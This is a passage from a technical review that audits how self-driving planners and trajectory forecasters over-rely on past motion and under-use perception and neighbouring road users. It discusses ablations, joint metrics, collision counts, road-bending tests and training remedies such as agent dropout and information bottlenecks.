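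In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled audit of Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from NVIDIA. On 120 recorded clips, they removed one input at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. Removing the ego history changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as much in a second set of clips with roadworks, crowds and unusual behaviour. The cameras had much more relative influence on sideways movement. Like VAD, Alpamayo-1.5 seems to set its speed mainly from the vehicle's past motion and to rely more on the images for steering.

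In 273 recorded situations with a stationary object near the car's path, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). This is only limited evidence against the planner, because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, which a good planner should ignore, and the driver had no need to brake for them.

Their simulated tests are better evidence. The researchers created pairs of scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle stood in the lane, and 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. A simple classifier detected the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's encoding of the images. So the information had reached the network, but this doesn't prove that the planning part could use it.

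In a closed-loop test, the car ahead of the ego vehicle stopped. In the 24 scenes where avoiding it required braking, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with normal driving, but still hit the car in 13. It had no collisions in these scenes when the car ahead kept moving. The model therefore reacts to the stopped car, but often too weakly to avoid hitting it. These hazards are simulated, so the collision rates do not estimate how often the model would crash on a real road.

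The model's written reasoning had even less effect on its speed. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. So an auditor cannot use the explanation as evidence of what controlled the plan.

### Removing one object at a time

Blanking all the cameras shows how much vision matters overall. To see which objects matter, *What Do They See?* removed them from camera images one at a time and measured how far Alpamayo 1's planned path moved.

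The study used the most crowded suitable moment from each of 210 nuScenes scenes. Detection and segmentation software outlined the cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other objects. An image generator then replaced one object at a time with a plausible background, producing 3,062 altered images. The planner received only a single still image from the front camera.

For each image, the model produced several possible paths, which the researchers averaged. With $\bar{p}_t$ for the average position at time step $t$, the effect of removing an object is

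$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{removed}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}}\right\rVert$$

Buses had the largest average effect, at 0.66 m, followed by fire hydrants (0.54 m), trucks (0.51 m), traffic lights (0.48 m), people (0.46 m) and cars (0.35 m). The ranking should not be taken as a sensible order of priorities, since fire hydrants came second, although their average comes from only 17 objects, and the most influential object in one scene was a tennis racket.

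Some results do make sense for driving. Traffic lights take up little of the image, but on average they affected the predicted path more than cars did. Removing a red light moved the path by an average of 0.76 m, compared with 0.23 m for a green one, although the software could identify the colour of only 22% of the lights.

The object rankings for a single trained model varied widely between three runs that differed only in the random numbers used to generate its paths. Only about 40% of the objects that ranked among the top three in a scene stayed there, and an object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. With about 15 objects per scene, random rankings would vary by roughly seven places. The rankings therefore contain some information, but not enough to identify which object mattered most in a particular scene. Jost and colleagues found similar instability between separately trained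 copies of a forecaster.

Random variation in the paths may account for many of the smaller effects. Running the model twice on the same unaltered image would show how much the average path varies by chance. The image editing also needs a control. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, compared with 13,932 for the second most influential, so removing it also meant repainting far more of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road or wall would help separate the effect of the missing object from that of the edit.

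Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases. *What Do They See?* interprets this as a sign that the model processes the scene more as a whole than object by object. One would also expect a similar figure if many removals shifted the path in arbitrary directions.

Another difficulty is that removing a road user from the input leaves the ego history unchanged. If the driver had already slowed for a pedestrian, the history still shows the slowing after the pedestrian is removed. A planner that follows its history will continue to slow, so the pedestrian will appear unimportant. Repeating the removals with a steady-motion history would show how much of the pedestrian's influence the original history had hidden.

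### Hiding past motion from the planner

One remedy for copying is dropout, which randomly hides parts of the input during training. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale removed the ego vehicle's past path from a random share of the training examples. Cheng and colleagues did the same with parts of the ego status, such as speed and acceleration, in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planners for Autonomous Driving* (2023).

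Dropout forces a network to learn some way of planning without its history, but the network may still copy the history when it is available, because copying lowers the error in those training examples. A planner trained with dropout therefore needs the same tests as any other.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, changed the architecture instead. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that plans from the scene without ego status in its camera encoder, another that uses ego status, and a module that combines the two. The table shows how AdaptiveAD and VAD responded to false speeds, with the open-loop error on nuScenes and the driving score on Bench2Drive.

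| Reported speed | VAD, error | AdaptiveAD, error | VAD, driving score | AdaptiveAD, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| One and a half times | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.6 | 19.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that their design, AdaptiveAD, greatly reduces reliance on ego status, but the figures support a smaller improvement. With a reported speed of zero, VAD's error is 9.1 times its normal value and AdaptiveAD's is 8.7 times. The driving score falls by 67% for VAD and by 60% for AdaptiveAD. AdaptiveAD does better in every row, but it already has much of that advantage when the reported speed is correct.

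The same table shows that open-loop error can be a poor predictor of driving performance. Halving the reported speed multiplies VAD's error by five but lowers its driving score by only 7%. Raising the speed by half produces almost the same error but cuts the driving score nearly in half. The distance error doesn't distinguish between paths that are too short and paths that are too long, but in traffic a path that is too long is more likely to end in a collision.

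Removing ego status from a planner's inputs may not remove past motion, because video also shows how fast the car is moving. Cercola and colleagues tested VaVAM, which plans from video without a separate speed input. In open-loop scoring, its planned paths hit obstacles less often than Alpamayo-1.5's, but in closed loop both models had collisions in the same scenes at the same rate, and VaVAM left the road in most runs. When the researchers gave VaVAM the same frame repeatedly, so that the video showed no motion, its planned paths became too short to reach any obstacle.

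Cercola and colleagues tried correcting Alpamayo-1.5 without retraining it. While the model generates a path, the correction pushes the path away from extending beyond a safe stopping point. When the correction was given the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The model can therefore produce a braking path.

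This result is mainly diagnostic because the correction was always on and used information that a car wouldn't have. The researchers also estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own image encoding. At new sites in the same simulator, this reduced the share of paths running into the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, but it failed in the more realistic simulator used for the closed-loop tests. Even after refitting, the estimator had trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a moving one, a distinction a planner needs when deciding whether to brake.

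### Which findings apply to forecasting other vehicles

When most of the driving in a dataset is straight, a low average error reveals little about whether a planner or a forecaster uses inputs other than past motion. An auditor can also apply the tests that Li and colleagues ran on planners to a forecaster, by giving it a false speed for the target or checking whether the target's motion enters the network by a second route.

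Copying recent motion is more dangerous in a planner than in a forecaster of other cars, because a planner's output determines the motion it later copies. When a forecaster predicts another car, that car's driver is watching the road, and her braking appears in the car's history whatever the forecast was. A forecast that copies recent motion is therefore late, since it changes only after she has reacted. If a planner copies recent motion, its car may not brake at all. The same feedback occurs when a forecaster controls the cars in a traffic simulation, as TrafficBots did in the experiment by Schofield and colleagues.

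Using past motion is also more justified when forecasting another vehicle's path than when planning the ego vehicle's. An oncoming driver who has slowed may have seen a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle's sensors cannot detect, so a forecaster should take the slowing into account. The ego vehicle's own slowing provides no such outside information because it only reflects the planner's output from a moment earlier.

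Roelofs and colleagues tested forecasters that predicted the ego vehicle's path from recorded histories. Their results therefore cannot show how the same models would behave if they were driving and their histories included their own mistakes.

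## Testing whether the reliance fails in interactive traffic

A forecaster that extends the target's recent motion will be accurate until another road user gives the target a reason to change course or speed. An auditor testing the forecaster in these interactions has to look for two opposite failures.

A forecaster that relies on a vehicle's own past motion can miss a road user who affects what the vehicle does next. Suppose a car is approaching a side street at a steady speed when a van starts to pull out. The car's driver will brake in half a second, but her past motion does not show this yet. A forecaster that ignores the van predicts that she will keep the same speed, so a self-driving car behind her brakes late.

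The opposite failure is to let an irrelevant neighbour change the prediction. For example, a lorry slows down on a service road behind a barrier, and the forecaster wrongly predicts that a car on the main road will slow down too. A self-driving car waiting to join the main road may then pull out in front of that car, expecting a gap that does not open.

An auditor can expose the first failure by scoring forecasts in scenes where a neighbour changed the target's motion, or by counting how often the predicted paths collide. The auditor can expose the second by altering an irrelevant neighbour or removing it, as Roelofs and colleagues did. The auditor needs both tests, because a forecaster that ignores all other road users will pass the second, and one that predicts braking whenever a vehicle is nearby can pass the first.

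### How an average hides a missed neighbour

In a made-up example, five of 100 scenes are interactive. Forecaster A ignores neighbours, and its error is 2.0 m in the interactive scenes and 0.8 m in the rest. Forecaster B uses neighbours well, so its error is 1.0 m in the interactive scenes and still 0.8 m in the rest.

B halves the error in scenes where neighbours matter, but its average error on the benchmark is 0.81 m, only 0.05 m lower than A's 0.86 m. Chance could easily produce a difference this large, since the standard deviation of MTR's error between training runs was about half that difference.

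A small side effect can even reverse the ranking. If B also reacts slightly to irrelevant cars, and this adds 0.06 m of error in each of the 95 ordinary scenes, its average error rises to 0.867 m. A developer who chooses by average error would then pick the forecaster that ignores neighbours.

### Scoring by degree of interaction

Scoring interactive scenes separately avoids this problem, but it requires rules for deciding which scenes are interactive. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) sets out such rules for its pedestrian benchmark, TrajNet++. A scene is static if the target hardly moves, and linear if an extended Kalman filter, which extrapolates smooth motion, predicts the endpoint closely enough. Any other scene counts as interacting if the target follows somebody, avoids somebody coming the other way, walks in a group or has another person in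 a region ahead during the predicted period. TrajNet++ consists mainly of interacting scenes and leaves out static ones.

These rules depend on how the target moved and who was nearby, which does not always reveal why it moved that way. A pedestrian who turns a corner with a stranger ahead of her counts as interacting, even if the stranger had no effect on her path. If she instead stands at the kerb throughout the scene because cars keep coming, she counts as static and the benchmark excludes her. Waiting for others is one of the most important interactions on the road, so a driving benchmark should not copy the rule that excludes static targets.

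Waymo's interactive scenes allow a similar comparison for vehicles. In the retraining experiment by Ettinger and colleagues, including neighbours as input reduced the error of forecasters with a map by 17% in interactive scenes and 12% in standard scenes. Neighbours seem to help more where there is more interaction, although the interactive score covers two vehicles jointly, which may account for part of the difference.

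Jost and colleagues' audit of BeTop can't confirm this, because it kept each target's interaction partner in the input and so didn't test the neighbour that probably mattered most.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Post-interactive Multimodal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, compared forecasters at three levels of interaction on the first Argoverse dataset. Their model, Pioformer, makes rough forecasts for all vehicles, then corrects them based on how they interact. It builds on HiVT, a 2022 graph-based forecaster, which they tested in a smaller and a larger version. The table gives the error in metres at three seconds for the best of six paths.

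| Interaction | HiVT-64 | HiVT-128 | Pioformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Moderate | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Strong | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.49 |

All three models have errors about two and a half times as large in scenes with strong interaction as in scenes with slight interaction. But in strong scenes many surrounding vehicles are also turning, and presumably many targets are too. Moderate scenes have more traffic than slight ones but still no turning. Pioformer's error rises by 0.21 m from slight to moderate and by 0.66 m from moderate to strong. Turns are hard to predict even on an empty road, so much of the second increase may come from turning rather than from neighbours.

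Pioformer's advantage over HiVT-64 is 0.24 m in strong scenes but at most 0.06 m in the others. Better use of neighbours could explain this, but so could Pioformer's larger network or its three-stage training. Huang and colleagues did not test a version without neighbours. When they trained Pioformer in a single stage, its overall error was 1.05 m, slightly worse than HiVT-64's 1.03 m.

Scenes can also be divided by how badly simple extrapolation fails. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) measures this as the distance between the true endpoint and the one a linear Kalman filter predicts. It scores MTR on nuScenes by the model's final error in metres plus a penalty of up to 1 for giving the best path a low probability. Adding training data from two other datasets improved the score from 4.52 to 2.97 in scenes where the filter missed by 30 to 50 m, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 where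 it missed by 50 to 100 m.

Assuming steady motion predicted the target's path poorly in those scenes, but the reason could be a neighbour, a red light, a bend or the driver's own choice. A fairer test would compare the same manoeuvre under different conditions, such as left turns with and without an oncoming car.

Selecting scenes by safety measures targets interaction more directly. In *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) describe measures such as the time until two vehicles would collide and the braking needed to prevent it, both of which by definition involve a second road user. They also want the selection to include drivers who avoid danger early through subtle manoeuvres. These cases are harder to find because a driver who gives way in good time leaves a wide safety margin in the recording.

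### Scoring all road users together

Interactive scenes also need a score that checks whether the forecasts for different road users are consistent with each other. Suppose cars A and B reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and a forecaster produces two joint futures, one in which both cars cross and one in which both wait. In reality, A crosses and B waits.

If the benchmark scores each car separately, it takes A's path from the first future and B's from the second, so the error is zero. But the first future contains a crash, and neither car ever crosses in the second.

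Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, show how the usual error differs from a joint one. Let $e_n^k$ be the average error for road user $n$ in future $k$. Then

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_k e_n^k, \qquad \text{JADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e_n^k$$

ADE uses the best predicted future for each road user separately, whereas JADE uses the same future for all of them. If a wrong decision at the bridge produces a 6 m error, and each future is wrong for a different one of the two cars, JADE is 3 m and ADE is zero.

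The next table compares the two scores for AgentFormer, an attention-based forecaster, on the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings. The forecaster produces 20 futures per scene.

| Recording | People per scene | ADE | JADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.4 | 0.45 m | 0.48 m |
| Hotel | 2.7 | 0.14 m | 0.24 m |
| Zara1 | 3.3 | 0.18 m | 0.29 m |
| Zara2 | 5.9 | 0.14 m | 0.30 m |
| UCY-Uni | 25.7 | 0.25 m | 0.62 m |

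The gap between ADE and JADE grows with the number of people, but it would grow even if nobody influenced anyone else. If five people each turn left or right independently, there are 32 possible combinations, and 20 predicted futures cannot cover them all. With 25 people, there are more than 33 million combinations. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster ignores neighbours.

### Counting predicted collisions

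Predicted collisions are easier to interpret because people almost always avoid real ones. Weng and colleagues counted the people whose predicted paths came within 0.2 m of someone else's at the same time. They tested AgentFormer as published and a version trained with an extra penalty on the joint error.

| Pedestrians | AgentFormer | With joint penalty | Recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking in a group | 10.3% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
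| Avoiding somebody | 20.1% | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Leading or following | 12.4% | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Average of the five recordings | 6.3% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The overall collision rate is far below the rate in any category because it weights the five recordings equally, and four of them have few people per scene. It understates how common the failure is, since pedestrians who had to avoid somebody made up 61% of all pedestrians and collided in a fifth of the forecasts.

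The joint penalty reduced collisions in every category without any change to AgentFormer's architecture, so part of the problem lay in the training objective. The same penalty reduced joint error by 4% in View Vertically, a forecaster that predicts a few waypoints and fills in the rest. Its forecasts therefore matched the recorded scenes more closely overall, but the average collision rate among the people in them rose from 7.7% to 8.8%.

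Kothari and colleagues isolated the effect of neighbours by changing only the network's interaction encoder. They counted how often the target's predicted path collided with the neighbours' predicted paths and, separately, with the neighbours' true paths. The next table shows some of their results on synthetic pedestrian data.

| Interaction encoder | Average error | Collisions with predicted paths | Collisions with true paths |
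|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 m | 19.0% | 7.1% |
| Sum over neighbours, as in Trajectron | 0.29 m | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Grid of occupied positions | 0.27 m | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| Largest values, as in Social GAN | 0.27 m | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Separate entries for the nearest neighbours | 0.24 m | 0.6% | 5.3% |

The grid and the Social GAN encoder have the same average distance error, but the grid leads to almost twice as many collisions between predicted paths.

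The last encoder almost eliminates collisions between predicted paths, but its predicted paths collide with the neighbours' true paths about as often as the Social GAN encoder's do. A model can learn to keep its own predictions apart without learning who will give way to whom. Counting collisions with true paths is therefore a more useful test of whether a forecaster anticipates real behaviour.

The number of neighbours matters too. The last encoder used only the four nearest people. Kothari and colleagues report that it avoided collisions less well when it took in everyone in the scene. They had expected distant people to introduce accidental correlations, a weakness that later audits found in driving forecasters.

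For vehicles, *MotionLM* measures how often the paths it predicts for different road users overlap. Navarro and colleagues (2026) instead use recorded paths to calculate collision rates. Three large forecasters had higher collision rates in that test than a simple model that did not use neighbours, though differences in accuracy confound that result.

### Bending the road

If a forecaster relies too much on past motion, it should fail when the same past leads to a different future. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, created such cases by bending the road ahead of the target car. In scenes from the first Argoverse dataset, they tried single bends, double bends and ripples of varying sharpness, all starting 5 m ahead of the car. For each forecaster and scene, they kept the version that sent the largest share of the predicted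 path off the road. If the car was going too fast for the bend, they slowed its recorded past motion so that a human driver could still have made the turn.

| Model | Off-road forecasts, original scenes | Off-road forecasts, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

The search could find a failure for LaneGCN in 66% of scenes, but this figure does not estimate how often the model would fail in another city. Bahari and colleagues did find real roads with similar bends in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where LaneGCN also predicted driving off the road.

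They noticed that in most training scenes the target's past motion already contained enough information about its future, so predicting it required little use of the road layout. In the altered scenes, the past motion gave almost no information about the bend. They offer this as a speculative explanation and did not measure how much each model relied on the target's history.

The finding is directly about the map. Because the neighbours moved with the road, the tracks of cars ahead of the target could also have revealed the bend, so the test cannot separate a failure to use those tracks from a failure to use the map. When Bahari and colleagues measured predicted collisions instead of off-road paths, the rate rose only from 0.55% to 1.68%. This small increase doesn't show that the forecasters handled interactions well, because bending a road gives drivers little new reason to yield to one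 another.

### Moving to other datasets and cities

Feng and colleagues tested transfer between real recordings. They converted three datasets to a common format, with two seconds of history and six seconds to predict, and trained three forecasters on each. The results for MTR use the score described above, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
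|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

The copy trained on nuScenes did more than three times as badly on Waymo as the copy trained on Waymo. Waymo has far more training data, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. When each dataset was limited to 30,000 training examples, AutoBot still transferred best after training on Waymo.

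Feng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of Waymo's scenes. Waymo has about twice as many turns as the other two datasets, and the Kalman filter's endpoint was within 10 m of the true one in only about 24% of cases, compared with 42% for nuScenes and 46% for Argoverse 2. Because Ettinger and colleagues selected Waymo's scenes partly for interaction, AutoBot may also have learned to use neighbours better by training on them. The transfer scores can't be used to separate this effect from that of learning more about turns.

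Differences in scores between cities are just as hard to attribute. An AutoBot model trained in Pittsburgh scored 2.4 in Pittsburgh, 2.7 in Boston and 3.5 in Singapore, where lower is better. Cars drive on the left in Singapore, which changes both who yields to whom and the shape of every turn. But the model trained in Boston scored worse in Pittsburgh (4.1) than in Singapore (3.4), so the side of the road cannot explain all of the differences.

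An auditor could measure the effect of neighbouring road users by training each model with and without them and testing both versions in the new city. If including neighbours improved forecasts in the training city but worsened them in the new one, the model would have learned relationships that do not transfer. Removing neighbours from a single trained model would be less informative, because both the city and the absence of neighbours would be unfamiliar to it.

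### Small changes to the input tracks

An auditor can also make small changes to the tracks in a familiar scene instead of moving the forecaster to a new city. Hagenus and colleagues distinguish between natural changes, which resemble normal driving, and adversarial ones, which are chosen to make the model fail as badly as possible. Random measurement noise is a milder test than either. The nuScenes models that Jost and colleagues audited were robust to such noise, but we can infer little from this about how they would respond to the worst possible change of the same size.

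In 2021, Saadatnejad and colleagues ran a search of this kind on pedestrian forecasters that were supposed to account for other people. According to Weng and colleagues' summary, well-placed changes made the models predict colliding paths. This casts doubt on how reliably the models avoid collisions, but a predicted collision after such a change can have more than one cause.

If the altered track belongs to the target, the forecaster may simply have miscalculated its speed. Suppose a model calculates speed from two positions 0.1 seconds apart. Moving the last position forward by 5 cm adds 0.5 metres per second, which moves the endpoint of an eight-second forecast 4 m forward. The predicted path could then run into another road user because the model relied on the target's own history.

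If the altered track belongs to a neighbour, a large shift in the target's forecast suggests that the model is too sensitive to that neighbour. An auditor should alter the target's track and the neighbour's track separately, by equal amounts, and compare the results. As in the removal tests, the auditor also needs changes that should alter the forecast, such as delaying a crossing car by two seconds so that the target no longer has to brake.

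After such a large change, the recorded future is no longer the correct target for the forecast. A simulator can generate a new target, but Hagenus and colleagues warn that simulated road users may not behave like real ones.

### Telling the network who interacts with whom

The tests so far do not show why a network fails to use neighbours well. One possible reason is that it cannot learn from the data which road users affect one another. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, November 2025) tested this. Its forecaster uses a graph of who influences whom, so the forecast for one road user can depend on the forecasts for others.

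The seven versions differ in how they obtain the graph. One learns it from the data alone, another treats all road users as independent, and a third links road users who are close together. A fourth links two road users if their paths cross, and whoever arrives first influences the other. A fifth also links them if their paths would have crossed had nobody slowed down, which covers a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The last two reverse the direction of influence in these two crossing rules.

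The crossing rules use true future paths only to create training labels. During testing, the network has to predict the links from past motion. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the joint error, in metres, over five training runs for four of the versions.

| Data | Learned from data | Independent | Crossing | Would have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 4.48 ± 4.56 | 2.21 ± 0.05 | 2.21 ± 0.10 | 2.18 ± 0.02 |
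| nuScenes | 5.48 ± 2.16 | 4.43 ± 0.11 | 4.31 ± 0.10 | 4.28 ± 0.09 |
| INTERACTION | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| rounD, location 0 | 7.23 ± 2.54 | 6.33 ± 0.43 | 5.89 ± 0.46 | 5.67 ± 0.30 |
| rounD, location 1 | 4.30 ± 1.96 | 3.59 ± 0.23 | 3.48 ± 0.15 | 3.54 ± 0.24 |
| rounD, location 2 | 3.44 ± 0.34 | 3.37 ± 0.13 | 3.55 ± 0.21 | 3.56 ± 0.13 |

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the version with no guidance was generally the worst. It had the highest error of the seven versions at two of the three roundabouts, but the distance-based version did worse than it on Argoverse and nuScenes.

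The standard deviations suggest that the problem may be unstable training rather than a general inability to learn interactions. On Argoverse, four runs with an error of about 2.2 m and one failed run at 13.6 m would produce an average of 4.48 m and a standard deviation of 4.56 m. One failed run in five would fit the nuScenes figures equally well. Learning the graph from data may therefore work about as well as the other methods in most runs and occasionally fail badly.

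The network passes information between road users only along the links in its graph, so the independent version, which has no such links, forecasts each road user without using its neighbours. Surprisingly, it had the lowest average error on INTERACTION, a dataset of crowded and highly interactive traffic, although most of the differences there are within the variation between runs. INTERACTION also requires predicting only three seconds ahead, which gives drivers little time to change course.

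Distance error may again understate the benefit. On nuScenes, the crossing rule improved the average error over the independent version by only 0.12 m but lowered the joint negative log-likelihood from 542 to 349. The links evidently helped on this dataset, but reversing the direction of influence made almost no difference to either score, so the benefit did not depend on telling the network correctly which road user influenced the other.

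### Does a low attribution score predict these failures?

The link between forecasters' attribution scores and their failure in interactive traffic is an inference from separate studies. Studies by Makansi and colleagues and by Jost and colleagues measured how much neighbours contributed to accuracy. Weng and colleagues reported collision rates and Bahari and colleagues reported off-road rates, but these came from other experiments, without attribution scores for the same forecasts.

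Kothari and colleagues count collisions and also use layer-wise relevance propagation to determine which neighbours and which of the target's past velocities a forecast depended on. Such an explanation can suggest why one forecast went wrong, but showing that low scores predict collisions requires comparing scores and collision rates across many forecasts or models. Cercola and colleagues measured both heavy reliance on past motion and closed-loop collisions in the planner Alpamayo-1.5, but results from one model cannot show whether less reliance would have meant fewer collisions.

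A direct test would compare copies of one forecaster trained from different random seeds, which share an architecture and training data but differ in how they respond to neighbours. An auditor could measure how much each copy relies on neighbours in one set of interactive scenes, then count how often its forecasts collide with recorded paths in another set. The two sets should be separate because error-based attribution uses the true path, so a forecast that misses badly could affect both measures. A third set, with similar manoeuvres but no interaction, would show whether the copies that rely less on neighbours are worse forecasters in general.

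## Training a forecaster to use the neighbours that matter

A good remedy makes a forecaster respond less to irrelevant neighbours without making it ignore the relevant ones. Most papers that propose a remedy test only the first part. They delete the agents that human labellers judged non-causal and measure how much the error changes. A forecaster with no neighbour input would pass this test, because its error would not change at all.

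Suppose that removing a causal car changes a forecaster's error by 0.60 m on average, and removing a non-causal car changes it by 0.12 m (the numbers are invented). If new training lowers these figures to 0.30 m and 0.06 m, the forecaster has halved its response to both kinds of car. If the first figure stays at 0.60 m and the second falls to 0.06 m, the forecaster has become better at selecting neighbours. A test that removes only non-causal cars can't distinguish these outcomes, because it gives 0.06 m for both.

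### Dropping agents during training

The simplest remedy is to delete some agents at random from the training scenes. Roelofs and colleagues tried two variants of this on the version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all agents. The first could delete any context agent, meaning any agent whose future the benchmark does not require the model to predict. The second could delete only static context agents. They deleted each eligible agent with a probability of 0.1, which worked better than 0.5 or 0.8. Neither variant needs human labels.

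The table gives the error for the ego vehicle in metres.

| Agents dropped in training | minADE | minADE without non-causal agents | Average absolute change | Change as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 25.1% |
| Any context agent | 0.948 | 0.988 | 0.209 | 22.0% |
| Static context agents | 0.819 | 0.837 | 0.183 | 22.3% |

Both versions reduced relative sensitivity by about the same amount. Dropping context agents of any kind made the forecasts less accurate, while dropping only static ones made them 9% more accurate. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that static agents are less likely to be causal. If training deletes the car that made the target brake, the recorded path still contains the braking, and the network has to learn to predict it without a visible cause. Deleting a car parked at the kerb usually leaves the correct answer unchanged. The rule is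 still crude, since a van stopped in the target's lane also counts as static, but a developer could exempt such vehicles.

It is unclear whether dropping static agents during training makes a model better at selecting relevant neighbours. Roelofs and colleagues tested the retrained models only by removing non-causal agents, a change very similar to the one used in training. Error on unaltered scenes also fell by 0.081 m, which is encouraging, but this is more than the 0.068 m by which the original model's error rose when all causal agents were removed. Some of the gain may therefore come from less overfitting in general and not from better use of neighbours.

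Roelofs and colleagues also used the human labels directly in training. They moved about 70% of the labelled scenes into the training data, dropped non-causal agents from those scenes with a probability of 0.1, and tested on the remaining 30%. The error fell from 0.395 to 0.373 m and the average absolute change from 0.150 to 0.138 m. As a share of the error, the change barely fell, from 38% to 37%. The experiment used a different version of MultiPath++, so its gains are not directly comparable with those from dropping static agents, but it gives little reason to label a whole training set by hand.

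More training data also reduces sensitivity, as the earlier removal tests showed, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the share of Waymo's training scenes from 10% to 80% cut the error of MultiPath++ from 1.222 to 0.901 m. Adding the last 20% lowered the error by only 0.001 m and the average absolute change by 0.010 m, whereas dropping static agents from the full dataset lowered the average absolute change by 0.043 m.

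### Limiting the information that neighbours supply

Instead of altering the scenes, a developer can restrict how much information about neighbours passes through the network. Jost and colleagues added a module called a conditional information bottleneck to the five forecasters they had audited. It sits after the encoder for surrounding agents and compresses their encodings before the network combines them with the map and the target's own track. Training minimises

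$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bottleneck}} = -I(Y; Z \mid H) + \beta\, I(S; Z \mid H)$$

alongside the usual forecasting objective. $S$ is the information about the neighbours, $H$ is the target's own history, $Z$ is the compressed version of $S$, and $Y$ is the target's future path. The quantity $I(A; B \mid C)$ is conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$ for somebody who already knows $C$.

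The first term rewards the compressed version for information about the future that is missing from the target's own history. If the target has already begun to brake, there is little reward for keeping information from a neighbour's track that predicts the braking. The second term penalises all the information the compressed version retains about the neighbours, useful or not, and the weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

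Suppose the tracks of a cutting-in car and a parked car each take 2 bits to represent, but the first adds 0.5 bits of information about the target's future and the second adds 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, keeping the cutting-in car changes the objective by −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so the network should keep it. Keeping the parked car changes the objective by −0.01 + 0.2 = +0.19, so the network should discard it. With $\beta = 0.3$, keeping even the cutting-in car raises the objective by 0.1, so the network should discard both. Depending on $\beta$, the same objective can therefore produce a forecaster that selects the relevant car or one that ignores both cars. Jost and colleagues chose $\beta$ by searching between 0.01 and 100.

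The objective also rewards keeping neighbours that help predict a vehicle's motion, even if they don't influence it. If a certain arrangement of parked cars happens to precede left turns in the training data, the first term rewards keeping those cars.

On Waymo's validation scenes, the bottleneck lowered MTR's minADE from 0.673 to 0.664 m and EDA's from 0.654 to 0.640 m. These gains of 1% and 2% are small but at least twice the standard deviation across five training runs. QEANet improved by 1%, which is within its normal variation. LAformer got worse by 4%, from 0.948 to 0.985 m, and BeTop by 3%, from 0.988 to 1.018 m.

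The next table shows how the bottleneck changed each model's use of neighbours. Each cell gives two values in metres, the first for the original model and the second for the model with the bottleneck. The middle column gives the increase in error when all neighbours are removed. The last column gives the decrease in error when only the helpful neighbours remain, which measures the harm done by the others. The rows for MTR and EDA cover scenes with at most 24 agents.

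| Model | minADE | Increase without neighbours | Decrease with only helpful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 → 1.042 | 0.063 → 0.067 | 0.092 → 0.065 |
| LAformer | 0.948 → 0.985 | 0.076 → 0.047 | 0.066 → 0.061 |
| MTR | 0.700 → 0.683 | 0.193 → 0.172 | 0.005 → 0.000 |
| EDA | 0.673 → 0.669 | 0.168 → 0.171 | 0.006 → 0.002 |
| BeTop | 0.988 → 1.018 | 0.233 → 0.223 | 0.076 → 0.081 |

Better selection of neighbours should reduce the values in the last column without reducing those in the middle one. QEANet fits this pattern best, but its error with only the helpful neighbours rose from 0.961 to 0.977 m, so the harm shrank partly because the helpful neighbours improved its forecasts less. Jost and colleagues also point out that QEANet improved by a similar amount when it received no neighbours, so better use of neighbours did not cause the improvement.

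Jost and colleagues conclude that MTR and EDA use their surroundings more selectively, because the loss from removing all neighbours increased. But in their figures, that loss fell for MTR and rose by only 0.003 m for EDA.

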